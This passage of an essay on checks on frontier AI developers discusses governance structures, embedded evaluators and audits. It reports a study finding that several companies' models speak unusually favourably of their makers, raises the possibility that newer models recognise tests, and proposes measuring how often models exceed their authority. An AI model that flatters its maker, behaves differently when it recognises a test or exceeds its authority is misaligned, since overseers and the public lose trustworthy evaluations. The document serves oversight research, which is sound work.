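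The seven founders control most other votes. A company they own together holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a majority of the founders decides how to cast them. Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners, but not from a mistake that the founders share. They have worked together for years, chose the company's mission and own huge stakes in the company. Founders can also lose their vote by selling too many shares, so the people in control must keep a financial interest in the company's success.

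The trust is the more promising check, since its members own no shares. But its power has not yet been publicly tested, and trustees who depend on the company for information may come to share its leaders' views. They would be more useful if they regularly heard from evaluators without Anthropic's managers present.

OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. But when this structure took effect in October 2025, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they couldn't independently judge strategies they had already approved there. Formal power is also of little use to a board that can't act without the support of staff and investors. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had full legal authority to do so, but he was back within five days because staff and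 investors were on his side.

Outside evaluators embedded in the company could supply what these bodies lack. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with access much like that of employees, and Altman said he would do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's version "somewhat embedded". McCandlish says METR's November work was separate from Anthropic's program, but he thinks it shows why such evaluators are a good idea.

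An embedded evaluator would see things that a visitor would miss, such as a test that a team quietly dropped. But she would work alongside the people she was assessing and might come to take their side. The safeguards from the Gujarat experiment would help, and she should probably also move to another developer every year or so.

A developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. Such a requirement can stop a company from withdrawing when the findings are bad, but a legal duty alone didn't make Gujarat's audits reliable. How reliable the Illinois audits are will depend largely on who picks the auditor, who sets the fee and whether anyone repeats the measurements.

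### AI models as judges of their makers

Developers increasingly use AI to evaluate AI, partly because there is too much material for people to read. Anthropic had Claude review the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the result. Claude is far from independent as a reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and could retrain it.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models favor the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss the stories, using 25 different prompts. Other models then scored how favorable each answer was to the company in the story. Finke and Casper adjusted for how negative each story was and how favorable each model was to companies in general, so a company's partiality score rises only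 if its models are unusually favorable to that company.

| Company | Partiality of its models |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

A score of 1 would mean that a company's models gave entirely favorable answers about their maker and entirely unfavorable ones about everyone else. The first four scores are too large to be due to chance, while the other three are consistent with no bias. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they probably did not go looking for a striking result.

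The study doesn't show why the models are partial. A company might have trained its model to protect the company's reputation, or the model might have learned a favorable view from text that employees wrote. At all four companies whose models were partial, the newest models were the least partial. That could be real progress, or those models may be better at recognizing a test. A model can also discuss bad news gently without underestimating a catastrophe, so the scores can't be used to estimate how far off Claude's review of Anthropic was.

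Most usefully, Finke and Casper found no sign that the models scoring the answers favored models from their own makers. The scoring models weren't told which company's model had written each answer. This suggests that AI judges can be reasonably fair if they can't identify which model they are judging. Anonymizing a safety report would be harder, since a model might recognize its maker's style or products.

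### A fair comparative test

None of these checks compared developers under equal conditions while also using evidence from inside each company and preventing companies from removing results. A test that did so would have to include every developer that might lead the field and those likely to replace the leader. The published report would identify any company that refused to take part or left early.

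The developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to the computing power they use. As in Gujarat, an outside body would assign the evaluators, pay them and have some of their work repeated. Evaluators would have the same access to each developer's best internal model for the same length of time. The outside body would set the measures and their weights before anyone saw a result.

The measures should correspond to the quantities that decide whether staying in the race is the lesser evil:

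| Measure | Quantity it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| How often a model exceeds its authority on identical tasks | Own risk and rival risk |
| Whether a hired team can steal a decoy model | Own risk and rival risk |
| Share of dated safety promises that the developer kept | Own risk and rival risk |
| How soon competitors match a product that a developer withholds | Replacement probability |
| Whether competitors shorten their testing after a developer's launch | Race cost |

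Some of the data for a common measure of the pace of AI progress already exist. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how quickly the basic training of its models has improved and proposed this as a shared measure. Anthropic has published the share of its research that AI leads and wants other developers to release comparable figures, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. So far, each company has proposed the measure it already had. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than benchmarks suggest, and that Anthropic has released less detail of this kind. A fair test should use both real work and benchmarks.

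The panel that reads the evidence should own no shares in any developer and should see files with company names removed. Any AI models that help with the reading should come from several makers. A developer could ask for cuts, but someone outside the company would decide whether a passage was dangerous to publish. A government body or a second panel would read the uncut version and say whether the public version represented it fairly.

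Staff at every developer would predict the results for their own company and its rivals before the results came out. Comparing the predictions with the results would measure self-serving bias directly. Suppose a developer's staff predict that its model will exceed its authority in 5% of tasks and that the most likely replacement's model will do so in 20%, but the actual rates are 8% and 15%. The staff underestimated their own model's rate by 3 percentage points and overestimated the rival's by 5, which shows bias even though they were right that their own model was safer.

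Evaluators would need about 325 tasks per model for an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 8% from one of 15% at the usual significance level. They would need about 12,000 to distinguish 8% from 9%. Developers with similar rates may therefore remain impossible to rank, and a company that claims to be slightly safer than its nearest rival is probably claiming something no one could know.

The test cannot measure the chance of catastrophe, however many tasks it includes, because a model that behaves well in tests may fail in a situation that nobody tried. The test can still show whether a developer has the advantage it claims on things that plausibly matter. Each developer should also state in advance what it will do if it has no such advantage.
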